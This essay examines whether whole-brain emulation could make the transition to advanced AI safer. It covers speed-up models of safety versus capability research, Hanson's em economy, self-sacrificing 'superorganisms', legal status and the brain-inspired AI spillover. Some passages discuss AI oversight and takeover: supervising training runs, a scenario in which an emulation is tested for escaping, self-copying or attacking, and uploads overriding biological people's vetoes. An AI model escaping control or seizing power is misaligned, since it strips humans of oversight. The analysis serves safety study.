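Good policy would help. If a planner is already making the best possible trade between safety and consumption, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as

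ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly the risk responds to safety policy, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation (β = 2 and γ = 1.5), the limit is 5, which leaves a lot of room. The formula also assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases can cover every laboratory in a city. This assumption fails for protective equipment, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk, and that bad enough policy could undo the benefits of speed.

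### How many people would have to be uploaded

If a fraction f of all people are uploaded, the average number of subjective years per person in a calendar year is

(1 − f) + fs

If half of humanity were uploaded and ran a thousand times faster, people would experience an average of about 500 subjective years per calendar year. If only one person in 100,000 were uploaded, or about 80,000 people in a world of eight billion, the average would be about 1.01. Raising it to 2 would take about one person in a thousand, or eight million uploads. The argument therefore requires uploading on a huge scale.

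The average also describes individuals poorly. With half the population uploaded, the average is about 500 subjective years per calendar year, but each upload lives a thousand, while everyone else lives one and faces the same yearly risk from asteroids as before. A lower average risk per subjective year would not by itself give a biological voter a reason to support the scheme.

A small group of uploads would speed up research far more than it would raise the average person's subjective time. Those 80,000 uploads would do as much thinking in a calendar year as 80 million biological people. If many of them worked on AI, it might arrive much sooner for everybody, though the average person would gain only about four days of subjective time per calendar year. Small-scale uploading could therefore bring much of the danger of faster research and almost none of the reduction in risk per subjective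 year. The case for it has to rest on the safety research the uploads would do.

### Computers that seem to get slower

Salamon's remark about computers starts from a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. According to his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The name plays on Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. Salamon suggests that the joke law would no longer apply to uploads, because they would speed up along with their computers.

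Thinking faster could be a considerable advantage for people supervising an AI. Nobody can read as fast as a program that writes 100 words a second, but to someone thinking a thousand times faster, it would produce one word every ten seconds. A three-month training run would last 250 subjective years, so the supervisors could examine every intermediate version of the system, though they would have long waits between versions.

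But faster chips can speed up AI systems as well as uploads, so better hardware alone leaves their relative speeds about the same. Programmers also make software run more efficiently on the same chips, which may be easier for designed AI than for a copy of a brain that nobody fully understands. An AI can also run as a million copies at once, and having time to read one of them carefully doesn't help much with the rest.

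Under the joke law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. That drop also depends on the growth of knowledge, which uploads would produce at their own pace. If the biological world sets the rate, uploads would experience 1,500 subjective years between drops. If the uploads' research sets it, with a drop every 18 subjective months, the minimum would fall by a point about every 13 hours in the outside world.

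Fast uploads might also do AI research more safely because computer hardware would improve slowly relative to their thinking. Bostrom worries, according to *Superintelligence 27*, that plentiful computing power lets people build machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. Chip factories would still need calendar months to produce anything, so uploaded researchers would have subjective centuries to think between generations of chips, and would presumably rely more on understanding. However, a world that runs most of its people as uploads must already have an enormous number of computers, and their owners could switch some over to running AI.

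### Would safety research gain more than AI research?

Uploads would have more time to think about safety before dangerous AI arrived, but they would also build the AI sooner. Suppose that running researchers s times faster speeds up capability work (making AI more powerful) by a factor of s^a and safety work by a factor of s^b. Each exponent is 1 if the work is pure thought and 0 if it depends entirely on hardware and experiments, which don't speed up.

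If dangerous AI takes a fixed amount of capability work, it arrives s^a times sooner. Safety researchers work s^b times faster in the meantime, so the amount of safety work they finish before it arrives changes by a factor of

s^b / s^a = s^(b − a)

This is greater than 1 only if b is greater than a, so uploading researchers helps only if safety work depends more on thinking, and less on hardware and experiments, than capability work does. The table shows the results if dangerous AI would otherwise be ten years away and all the researchers in both fields are uploaded. It includes a fivefold speed-up because that is the likely maximum according to a 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition.

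| Speed-up | a | b | Dangerous AI arrives in | Subjective years until then | Safety work done, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 years | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 months | 316 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 15 days | 40 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 years | 22 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 years | 14 | 6.2 |

In the third row, researchers finish only about 1.3 years' worth of safety work before dangerous AI arrives, so the AI is probably much more dangerous when it comes. Someone counting risk per subjective year might still call this an improvement, because the researchers live through 40 years before then, four times as many as they would have without uploading. At a fivefold speed-up, the potential gain and loss are both smaller.

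### What anyone knows about the two exponents

Nobody has measured a or b for uploads, because no uploads exist. Designed AI raises a similar question, because automated AI researchers would also think quickly but have to wait for computing power and experimental results. In 2026 it was still unclear how much these bottlenecks would slow AI progress. An answer would settle only a, and the argument for uploading depends on the difference between a and b.

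The formula may also be too generous to fast thinkers. It assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power, at least to some extent. If some experiments are unavoidable, the benefit of speed has a ceiling. Suppose that a project running at ordinary speed spends a fraction c of its time waiting for experiments. Thinking s times faster then speeds up the whole project by a factor of

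1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

If capability researchers spend 20% of their time waiting, thinking a hundred times as fast makes their work 4.8 times as fast, and thinking a thousand times as fast makes it only 5 times as fast. If safety researchers spend 5% of their time waiting, a thousandfold speed-up in thought makes their work nearly 20 times as fast, and they finish almost four times as much of it before dangerous AI arrives as they would have without uploading. If the percentages are swapped, they finish about a quarter as much as they would have without uploading.

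Safety work may need less hardware, because theoretical work needs very little and someone who studies a finished model doesn't have to train it again. However, much safety research consists of experiments on large models, and some of it may be impossible until the dangerous systems exist. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes a paper in which Bostrom considers what would be best for people alive today. He often favours moving fairly quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because studying actual systems would bring rapid gains in safety. If he is right about those gains, centuries of thought before such a system exists are worth less than they seem.

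Sped-up uploads would be far more useful during a pause in capability work. If everyone stopped that work for six months, uploads running a thousand times faster would finish about 16 years' worth of safety work if b is 0.5, and about 126 years' worth if b is 0.8. Whether a was larger than b would no longer matter, because capability work would have stopped. The main difficulty would be enforcing the pause, since the uploaded researchers would experience it as 500 years.

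People could also slow AI down without uploading anybody. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Such a delay would give people more calendar time, which is useful for experiments and legislation as well as for thought. It would also expose them to state risks for longer. At the 0.1% a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, ten extra years would add about one percentage point of risk, almost none of it natural. Someone who put the risk from AI at 10% should still favor the delay if it would reduce that risk by more than about a tenth.

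Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results don't rule out such a policy. They argue against slowing all technology, but say explicitly that their paper isn't an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

### Slow people and vulnerable machines

A faster world could be very dangerous for people who stayed biological. Suppose again that the uploads' activities carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 per subjective year, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. At a thousandfold speed-up, biological people would face a risk of 1 in 100 per calendar year, which adds up to about 40% over fifty years. The risk is higher because the uploads would fit a thousand times as many wars and experiments into each calendar year, although each would be no more reckless than before.

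Biological institutions would also have trouble keeping up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar problem with rapid progress in AI, which could force the world to deal with new weapons, the rights of digital beings and possible seizures of power much faster than usual. If uploads drove the changes, a government elected for four years might face 4,000 years' worth of developments before the next election.

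Uploads would have a new vulnerability because they would depend on buildings full of computers. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of uploads who might all live in a few giant cities. A few big bombs could then kill them all. Uploads might handle existing threats better than biological people, but the essay warns that this new threat could outweigh that benefit, and calls the calculation "murky".

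Running at high speed would encourage uploads to crowd together. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel between distant continents and back, and to an upload running a thousand times faster than a biological person, that delay would feel like more than a minute and a half. Uploads who wanted to have a normal conversation would have to live near each other. Backup copies in remote places would offer some protection, as long as enough computers and power stations survived to run them.

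Risk per subjective year gives very little weight to this danger. Let h be the yearly risk before uploading, and let v be the extra yearly risk from moving everyone into data centres. The new risk per subjective year is (h + v)/s, which is lower than h as long as

v < (s − 1)h

If h is 1 in 10,000 and uploads run a thousand times faster, v could be almost 10% per calendar year. Civilisation could then expect to last about ten calendar years, but its risk per subjective year would still be slightly lower than before anyone uploaded.

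### Are subjective years the right thing to count?

Some people might accept that trade. Ten calendar years at a thousandfold speed-up contain 10,000 years of experience, and anyone who mainly cares how much life people get to live could reasonably count them all. Even when the dangers are less extreme, whether uploading looks better or worse can depend on whether we count subjective or calendar years. If the calendar hazard is 1 in 10,000 per calendar year and the self-made hazard is 1 in 100,000 per subjective year, a civilisation at ordinary speed can expect to last about 9,100 years. At a thousandfold speed-up, it can expect about 99,000 subjective years, nearly eleven times as many, but only 99 calendar years.

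Counting subjective years also assumes that an upload's year is worth as much as a biological person's. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* explicitly makes a related assumption, that "human-life-equivalents" are a unit that will keep its moral meaning over cosmological timescales. If uploads aren't conscious, their subjective years contain no experience, and uploading most people would itself be a catastrophe. Scientific American's essay describes this as the biggest risk of the technology.

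Calendar years are not obviously a better unit than subjective time. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that a century in the far future could be worth more than a billion times as much as the present one if value grows with a civilisation's energy use. If so, giving every calendar century equal weight would be a serious mistake.

Another problem with counting subjective years per person is that a planner could lower the measured risk simply by having fewer people and running them faster. Running one upload at a thousand times human speed takes about as much computing as running a thousand uploads at human speed. With a fixed stock of computers, both options produce the same total experience per calendar year, and an asteroid would cut short the same amount. Yet the risk per person per subjective year is a thousand times lower for the single fast upload.

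For someone who wants humanity to survive the arrival of AI, the right measure is the total chance of catastrophe, not either rate. Extra subjective years lower that chance only if people can use them to complete useful safety work before somebody finishes building the AI.

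## Social conditions: who is uploaded, who controls the copies, and how they are treated

Whether uploads would spend their extra time on safety depends on who employs them, who owns the computers they run on and what the law lets those owners do. Most of the evidence comes from scenario studies, which assume that uploads exist and then use economics, evolutionary theory or informed judgement to work out what would happen next. Nobody can test the results yet, so each study's assumptions matter a great deal.

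### An economy of copied workers

Robin Hanson developed the most detailed scenario. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he considered what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they could build human-level AI. He expected fast, cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard or short would multiply, and wages would fall. His later book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an upload), applies standard theories from the physical and social sciences to such a world. The scenario assumes that uploads behave much like the people they came from and can do little to limit competition for work.

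The fall in wages follows from those assumptions. Suppose a skilled upload earns $50 an hour and its computer rents for $10 an hour. Whoever makes another copy gains $40 an hour, so people keep making copies. The added copies push wages down and computer rents up until a copy earns barely enough to cover its running costs.

It is less clear how close to that limit wages would settle. In a review titled *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether Hanson means 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thinks he hints at 50%. The difference matters for safety because an upload earning 50% above subsistence could spend a third of its income on things other than staying alive, such as research that no employer wants, while one earning 1% above could spend almost nothing on them.

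In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says most uploads would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Longer-lived uploads would work for perhaps a subjective century before retiring to a slower speed. All biological people would have to stop working, though collectively they would be rich.

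The whole era might last only a year or two. Hanson bases this estimate on past economic growth in a talk also called *The Age of Em*. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and every 15 years since industry began. If the pattern continued, the next economy would double about every month, and something else would replace it after a year or two. Two past transitions are weak evidence about a third. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a month as about 83 years, so growth would seem slower to it than it does to people today.

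For the safety argument, the main gap in Hanson's scenario is that he says he does not know what would follow the upload era. The case for uploading first depends on what happens then.

The economist Bryan Caplan disputes the psychology in Hanson's scenario. He argues at Econlib (2016) that employers who could choose a tiny sample of humanity to copy would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He thinks most of Hanson's details are therefore roughly the opposite of what would happen. This seems a strong objection to the details, but it doesn't address the argument about wages. Docile uploads would be easier for biological people to live with, but they would also serve a dictator well.

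In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan argues that biological people would stay in charge of robot-like minds, but that humanlike uploads would probably do terrible things to the first biological people they met. Even a small risk of conflict in each generation would add up quickly, because uploads running a thousand times faster than biological people would go through about 40 generations of 25 years in each calendar year.

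### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman thinks an economy of emulations would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of self-sacrificing copies. He suggests that an employer could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour by running a fresh copy of a worker at her most alert for each task, then deleting it. An employer could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would cooperate with these practices, whereas a worker who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

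Some people might already be willing to accept deletion if another copy of them keeps running. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that this doesn't settle whether someone would accept deletion in practice. But a few volunteers would be enough for their copies to displace other uploads. When wages are barely above the cost of a computer, even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and uploads who refuse deletion can no longer afford the computers they need to run.

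A country could ban the practice, but its rivals might not. If two economies started equal and one doubled every four weeks while the other doubled every eight, the faster one would be about 90 times as large after a year. Shulman also expects superorganisms to be more willing to fight. He imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but leads to retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism would see it as no different from any other day's deletions, since it could replace the lost members once it had built new computers. The example is somewhat unrealistic, because a nuclear exchange would also destroy the factories and power stations needed to build the computers, but leaders who do not fear death are still harder to deter.

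The same loyalty could solve problems that human governments can't. A state could staff its police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, replacing each copy after a short period of work, before it had time to change its mind. There could be one such official for every other resident. Two states that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of copies from both sides. To keep either government from learning military secrets, the inspectors could send only public messages too short to hide codes, and operators would regularly restore them to an earlier state. Shulman thinks the system could grow to cover the world. It could then enforce limits on dangerous technology, a liberal constitution, or a permanent totalitarian regime.

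Emulated inspectors could help enforce a worldwide halt to AI development, but they may not exist when it begins. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds most of the value of emulation research in a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature, and considers that scenario unlikely. If emulation does need that time, the moratorium would have to hold for years before the inspectors could help enforce it.

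Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch, and much of its argument depends on competition being intense. If wages stayed 50% above subsistence, an upload could be a third less productive than its rivals and still cover its living costs. He advises selecting, testing and educating the first uploads carefully, since any later superorganisms would probably descend from them.

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) identify two main uncertainties about the future of emulation: whether engineers can develop tiny probes that collect data from inside a living brain, and whether the culture around the technology becomes cooperative or competitive. Of the four scenarios these produce, they consider the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends". This is a judgement about culture, so it doesn't refute Hanson and Shulman, who derive their results from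 incentives. But those results depend on nobody managing to change the incentives.

If the probes made it possible to upload people without killing them, a much wider range of people might volunteer.

### Early uploads on slow computers

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risk probably depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last: scanning, an understanding of how neurons work, or sufficiently powerful computers. If computers arrive last, the first uploads will be slow, expensive and few, and society will have time to adjust. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, powerful computers will already exist, and a large population of fast uploads could appear almost at once. They therefore conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner.

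Suppose running one upload at human speed costs $100 million a year, and the cost halves every two years. A project with $1 billion a year could run ten uploads. If the same breakthrough came twenty years later, the same budget would run about 10,000.

This advice conflicts with the hope that a small team of fast uploads could do centuries of alignment research in a few years. Slow computers make the arrival of uploads gradual by limiting what uploads can do, including safety research. Anyone who wants both a gradual arrival and a large speed-up has to assume a long interval between them in which nobody builds dangerous AI by other means.

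Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of uploads would be larger. Presumably many different people could start running at about the same time from stored scans, so the first upload would not be alone. But the scans could be stolen, and the people scanned would have consented years before anyone knew what they were consenting to.

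Their third point concerns computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if that time is easy to steal. An upload who could break into other people's computers could multiply without paying for hardware, and a thief with someone's scan could run as many copies of her as his computers could hold. Defenders would have to find every copy, because the thief could make more from any that remained.

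Weak security would also make arms races worse. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley describes groups of uploads that have reason to fear one another and therefore an incentive to attack first, which might lead to unexpected escalation. He also shares Koene's worry that a bad actor could gain power through emulation. Even peaceful competition would be dangerous, because the uploads who made the most copies of themselves might come to own everything.

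Eckersley gives an unusual reason to expect more inequality. Today a billionaire who is a poor leader will probably run an unsuccessful organisation, because he has to manage the people who do the work. An upload could hire copies of itself, which would share its goals and need little management, so a thousandfold increase in its wealth could let it do a thousand times as much. This may overstate the case, since the copies would also share the same blind spots and gaps in knowledge, but what a wealthy upload could do would still depend less on its ability to manage others.

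### A few owners or open access

Whether to publish the technology depends partly on whether people can keep the computers that run uploads secure. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if they can, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean tentatively towards the first view, so they recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

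If a single organization or a few licensed operators controlled emulation technology, they could more easily prevent careless modification of the emulations, but they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Open access would spread that advantage, but nobody could withdraw the technology after a disaster.

A compromise between these positions is possible because an emulation program and a brain scan are different files. Researchers could publish the program but keep each scan private. Outsiders could then look for flaws in the program, and no single group would control it. This would avoid giving every owner of a large computer a ready-made workforce, though it would not stop a government from scanning its own citizens.

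There is a stronger case for thinking about uploading now than for acting on it. According to Scientific American, people already face a decision about whether to speed up or slow down neuroscience, brain imaging and the other fields that uploading needs. Eckersley and Sandberg's argument favours speeding them up if computers keep improving. But they compare early uploads with late ones, which leaves open whether the same research would bring dangerous designed AI sooner.

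### Who would go first

In these scenarios, the people uploaded would include risk-takers attracted by a destructive procedure and people whom employers chose for their productivity and, if Caplan is right, their obedience. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views about personal identity, which in practice means that they don't much mind being deleted. None of this selects for caution, the trait that the safety plan needs most.

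A project could avoid asking healthy people to die by starting with the brains of people who had arranged to have them frozen at death. These donors are also an unusual group, but the project could first upload those who cared about AI safety. They might even volunteer to be uploaded early, when the risk of permanent loss was highest. But if several projects were racing, the one least selective about its donors would probably start first.

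Deliberately selecting who is uploaded creates a political problem. In an online exchange about uploading as a route to safe AI, a supporter proposed choosing the first few batches of people for their skill in philosophy, so that an early misconception would not become permanent. A critic replied that they would not represent humanity. People who are good at philosophy are much more likely to be atheists, for example, so a great many religious people would have reason to oppose the project.

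The critic also asked why the first uploads, once they had power, would choose to upload everyone else. The supporter could not guarantee that they would. He said that if he were among them, he would probably upload many members of his own intellectual community next, and would not try to rule alone. This is not very reassuring to people outside that community. Others could rely on a promise from the first uploads only to the extent that they could enforce it, so whoever selected those uploads would need to keep control of the hardware until the later batches were running.

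This dispute stems from different views of what would count as failure. The supporter mainly wants to prevent extinction and would accept losing 10 or 20% of the value of humanity's future. The critic also fears that people with the resources of whole galaxies might use them to do terrible things, and would prefer to pause AI for decades while humanity makes progress on the underlying philosophy. The supporter would welcome a long pause but thinks it would become harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. If he is right, choosing an imperfect first group may be better than waiting for a fair one.

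Uploading everyone would avoid the problem of selection, but if employers want copies of only a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, the other eight billion uploads would have no wages to pay for their computers. Somebody would have to support them, or governments would have to limit copying so that ordinary uploads could find work. Running them slowly would be cheaper, but they would lose the speed-up that was supposed to lower their risk per subjective year.

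### What mass uploading would require of the law

Governments would have to decide whether scanning a living volunteer counts as killing her and whether she consented freely. If biological workers could no longer earn anything, people might agree to the procedure because they were poor rather than because they wanted it. The survey of philosophers is weak evidence of how many people would agree willingly, because the respondents were judging an imaginary machine and risked nothing by answering.

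Lawmakers would then have to define the upload's legal status. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, consider a whole-brain simulation plausible and note that it raises questions about moral status and personal agency. The upload's fidelity would also matter legally. If a copy of a woman remembers signing her mortgage but has lost half her memories, it might be a person but not the same person, and a court would need some test to decide whether it could keep her house.

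Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo, points out that rights alone might not be enough. An upload with rights could still have a life not worth living, or be unable to say what it wanted. He asks whether its operators would then switch it off or store it indefinitely. He also asks whether an upload has a right to run in real time, since one that ran much more slowly could not take part in ordinary society. People might also copy digital minds illegally or dispute who owned a scan.

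Ownership is especially difficult because a copy has its own interests from the moment it starts to run. Letting the original person own her copies would mean letting her own people. If each copy owns itself instead, someone who makes a thousand copies may have created a thousand people with equal claims to her savings, marriage and name. A law could require people to provide for every copy they make, as parents provide for children, which would at least give them a reason to think carefully before copying themselves.

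A right not to be deleted would also require limits on copying. If the state guaranteed every upload a computer to run on, anyone could create an unlimited number of people whom the state was obliged to support. Running retired uploads at a thousandth of their working speed would cut the computing each one needs to about a thousandth, but the number of retired copies would keep growing.

Elections would need new rules too. If every upload had a vote, anyone with enough computers could quickly make enough copies to form a majority. Allowing one vote per original person would prevent this, but a thousand copies who had lived apart for subjective centuries would then have to share a single vote.

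People who declined to upload would be slower than uploads and unable to earn a living, and they would soon be a small minority. In 1994 Hanson argued that total wealth would rise, so everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them. Both the tax and biological people's investments would depend on uploads continuing to obey laws they could easily change. Biological people might keep a veto over some decisions, or physical control of the power supply, but uploads might have little patience with waiting for much slower people to decide whether to use a veto.

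### Making uploads safe and treating them rightly

Even if uploads formally had these rights, safety work might violate them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if an AI system deserves moral consideration, aligning it is likely to wrong it seriously.

They develop the argument through a story set in 2080 about an emulation called Emma. A company named OpenMind builds her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjusts her by trial and error until she can think coherently. Her engineers repeatedly let her believe that she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, they erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They induce fear and anxiety to discourage unwanted thoughts, and subject her to betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals survive. After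 copies of Emma have undergone tests together for about 10 billion subjective years, OpenMind starts selling her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story. OpenMind creates Emma for its own purposes and destroys many versions of her. It makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. She could also suffer harms that nobody has thought of, because her mind would pass through states that no human has been in.

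OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that a pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch a colleague, and that a later copy's pleasure cannot compensate an earlier copy who was deleted. The company might also claim that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad think this excuse is partly self-fulfilling, since a race becomes more likely if every company reasons this way. OpenMind also could not easily ask for Emma's consent, because it would already have shaped her mind by the time she could give it, and it would have to deceive her to test her.

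The argument doesn't require certainty that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad consider it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests match an ordinary human's below 1%. At 1%, 10 billion subjective years of testing would amount to an expected 100 million years of such treatment for someone who matters as much as a human. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible, but they think developers should delay such systems until these problems are resolved.

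This may apply less to uploads in the usual sense. Emma has no single original, and her makers have to train her values almost from scratch. A faithful copy of a decent person whose character is well known would need far less correction. The copy would also remember agreeing to the project, which makes consent less of a problem, except for treatment the person could not have imagined beforehand.

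However, the plans for making uploads trustworthy involve several of the ten wrongs, including surveillance, deletion, and probably deception and confinement. In Salamon's plan, operators would test an upload repeatedly from a saved state. In Shulman's, they would also inspect her mind directly and stage situations to test her loyalty. Doing less of this would leave developers with less evidence that the upload was safe. Mistreatment could also make an upload dangerous by giving her a reason to turn against her employers.

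Development would do harm before anyone produced a faithful copy. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues in developing the technology. Some of these emulations could be confused or in pain and unable to say so. Research on animals raises the problem even earlier. Sandberg's paper on the ethics of the field, as summarized in *Can software suffer?* (2014), covers emulating both human and animal brains.

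### Mass suffering and permanent rule

Uploads could suffer on a scale that biological people cannot, because whoever controls a virtual environment controls everything its inhabitants see and feel, and can copy the inhabitants. If the police took a week to find a stolen copy running a thousand times faster than a biological person, the victim would have endured about 19 years of captivity. If the thief had run a million copies, each would have endured the same. Preventing this would mean inspecting what people run on their own computers, and that kind of surveillance also helps a tyrant.

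The supporter of uploading in the online exchange thinks good government could prevent such abuses, though he admits humanity's record is poor. Many countries with laws against animal cruelty, for example, also have factory farms. He is unsure whether a society of uploads would be easier or harder to govern, because surveillance might be easier but the possible abuses would be much larger.

A bad regime could also last much longer. Dictatorships today often weaken when the ruler dies, officials lose faith or a new generation wants something different. An uploaded ruler need not age, and could restore officials from copies made when they were most loyal. If the citizens lived in a virtual world, its programmers could reset it to an earlier state whenever somebody else was about to take power. People outside could still attack the computers, unless the regime ruled everywhere or had moved its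 machines to another star system.

A good government could use the same methods to protect basic rights indefinitely, but it would have to be confident about which rights to include. A government that had made slavery permanently legal, or permanently denied women the vote, might have been just as confident.

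## What partial success would produce: brain-inspired AI and approximate uploads

The scenarios of Hanson, Shulman and others begin once uploads exist. A research programme that stopped well short of that could still produce brain scans, recordings of neural activity, models of neurons and software for working with them. AI developers could use these to build brain-inspired AI, which would have some of the brain's abilities but no particular person's character. Other researchers could use them to train approximate uploads, which imitate a particular person without a full scan of her brain. Both would probably arrive before any real upload, so the case for funding emulation depends heavily on how dangerous or useful they would be.

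### How emulation research could speed up other AI

Bostrom predicted in The Conversation that emulation work would "probably spill over" into brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a person. AI developers may need only a few of the brain's principles rather than the nearly complete detail an upload requires. People already knew in 2014 that the brain is a neural network, learns from rewards and processes perception in a hierarchy. Bostrom thought a few more such discoveries might let someone build a capable system without getting the biology right.

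One critic of emulation research argues that this creates a dilemma. Many features of the brain contribute to intelligence, and some are much easier to study than others. For example, researchers can measure a fast electrical signal more easily than a change in gene activity that takes hours. They will therefore learn to reproduce the brain's machinery piece by piece, and for years they will be able to copy useful parts of it but not a whole person. Even an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron would count as such a part. Either these partial results are useless for AI, in which case the project is still far from an upload, or they are useful, and AI companies are better equipped than anyone else to exploit them.

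The critic says that one neuroscientist at Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, wants to gather data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". But if Flourish or a similar company is going to find the algorithm anyway, an emulation project adds less danger, and the critic accepts that racing to build an upload might then make sense.

Developers might not need to understand the brain to build AI from brain data. In an online discussion of uploading, one commenter described "brain imitation learning", in which an artificial network learns to reproduce activity recorded from real brains. The recordings contain information about how brains represent the world, so they could give an AI system a head start, much as training on large amounts of text does for a language model. The commenter cited a 2020 project that reconstructed photographs from the brain activity of people looking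 at them. Laboratories would have to scan parts of many brains before they could scan a whole human one, and he asked what they would do with the expensive data in the meantime. He expected the resulting systems to arrive years or decades before the first upload and not to be copies of any particular person.

There may soon be enough data to try this. Patrick Mineault of the AI institute Mila estimated in a talk that about a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to a trillion tokens, the word fragments on which language models train (summarized in Rao 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). He thought the available data might be close to the right amount. Mineault wants to build virtual brains so that neuroscientists can experiment faster and use fewer animals, but an AI company could train on the same recordings. A million hours is 114 years of continuous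 recording, so the data would have to come from many brains, and the model would resemble brains in general more than any individual brain.

### Why Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI the least safe

Bostrom ranks brain-inspired AI below both uploads and designed AI. An upload would start with human motives. Designed AI need not have them, but its developers might understand it, especially if they derived it from mathematical principles. Brain-inspired AI could lack both advantages. Bostrom compares building it to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers without understanding the subject.

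Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, plots this ranking as a J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to the human brain. On this curve, safety first falls as designs become more brain-like, because they get messier and harder to align. It then rises above its starting point as designs approach a full copy, because the system also acquires compassion and other human values. Someone who accepts the curve could think uploads are the safest kind of AI and still oppose a push for them, because the push might produce only a partly brain-like AI near the curve's low point.

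Eth based the curve on an argument rather than measurements, and designed AI has changed since then. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* argues that modern machine-learning models already resemble the cortex, the brain's outer layer, since both are large neural networks that learn mostly from unlabelled data. If so, today's AI already lacks much of the clarity that Bostrom valued in designed AI, and a more brain-like successor might be only slightly harder to understand. The main harm from emulation research would then be that it brought powerful AI sooner.

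The rise at the other end of the curve could also start earlier. Eth assumes that human values come only with a nearly complete copy, but researchers might be able to copy the circuits behind compassion separately. *Biological superintelligence* therefore lists brain-inspired AI, uploads and brain implants as possible solutions to AI safety. Nobody has shown that compassion can be separated from the rest of a human mind, so this possibility is a reason to doubt the depth of the dip but doesn't justify aiming for that range.

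### Could a project keep its discoveries to itself?

The critic considers it implausible that a single well-funded project could prevent spillover by publishing nothing until it had a working upload. The work would take many years, staff would leave with what they had learned, and even the news that a method worked would help competitors.

A project could also try to copy the brain without learning how it works. This might succeed with a scanner that recorded every atom and an impossibly powerful computer. Real projects have to take shortcuts, such as testing models on small pieces of tissue and using simplified neurons. Any method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which an AI company could then train for its own purposes.

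Zanichelli and colleagues think recordings of individual cells throughout a living human brain will probably never be available, so researchers may be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. Each gap filled this way makes the system more capable but weakens the reason for trusting it, because a trained component can do a brain region's job in a different way. The critic imagines an emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges because its learning rules are not human.

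This seems to be the strongest part of the critic's case, because it applies even if nothing leaks. The size of the spillover is much less certain. The critic, who is not a neuroscientist, thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. An emulation programme would therefore have to be far more productive than the rest of the field to do serious harm. That is hard to believe with today's small budgets, but more plausible for a crash programme costing billions.

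### How likely would success have to be?

Suppose that a successful emulation programme lowers existential risk by b percentage points, that a failed one raises it by c, and that the chance of success is p. The programme lowers the expected risk only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means that

p > c/(b + c)

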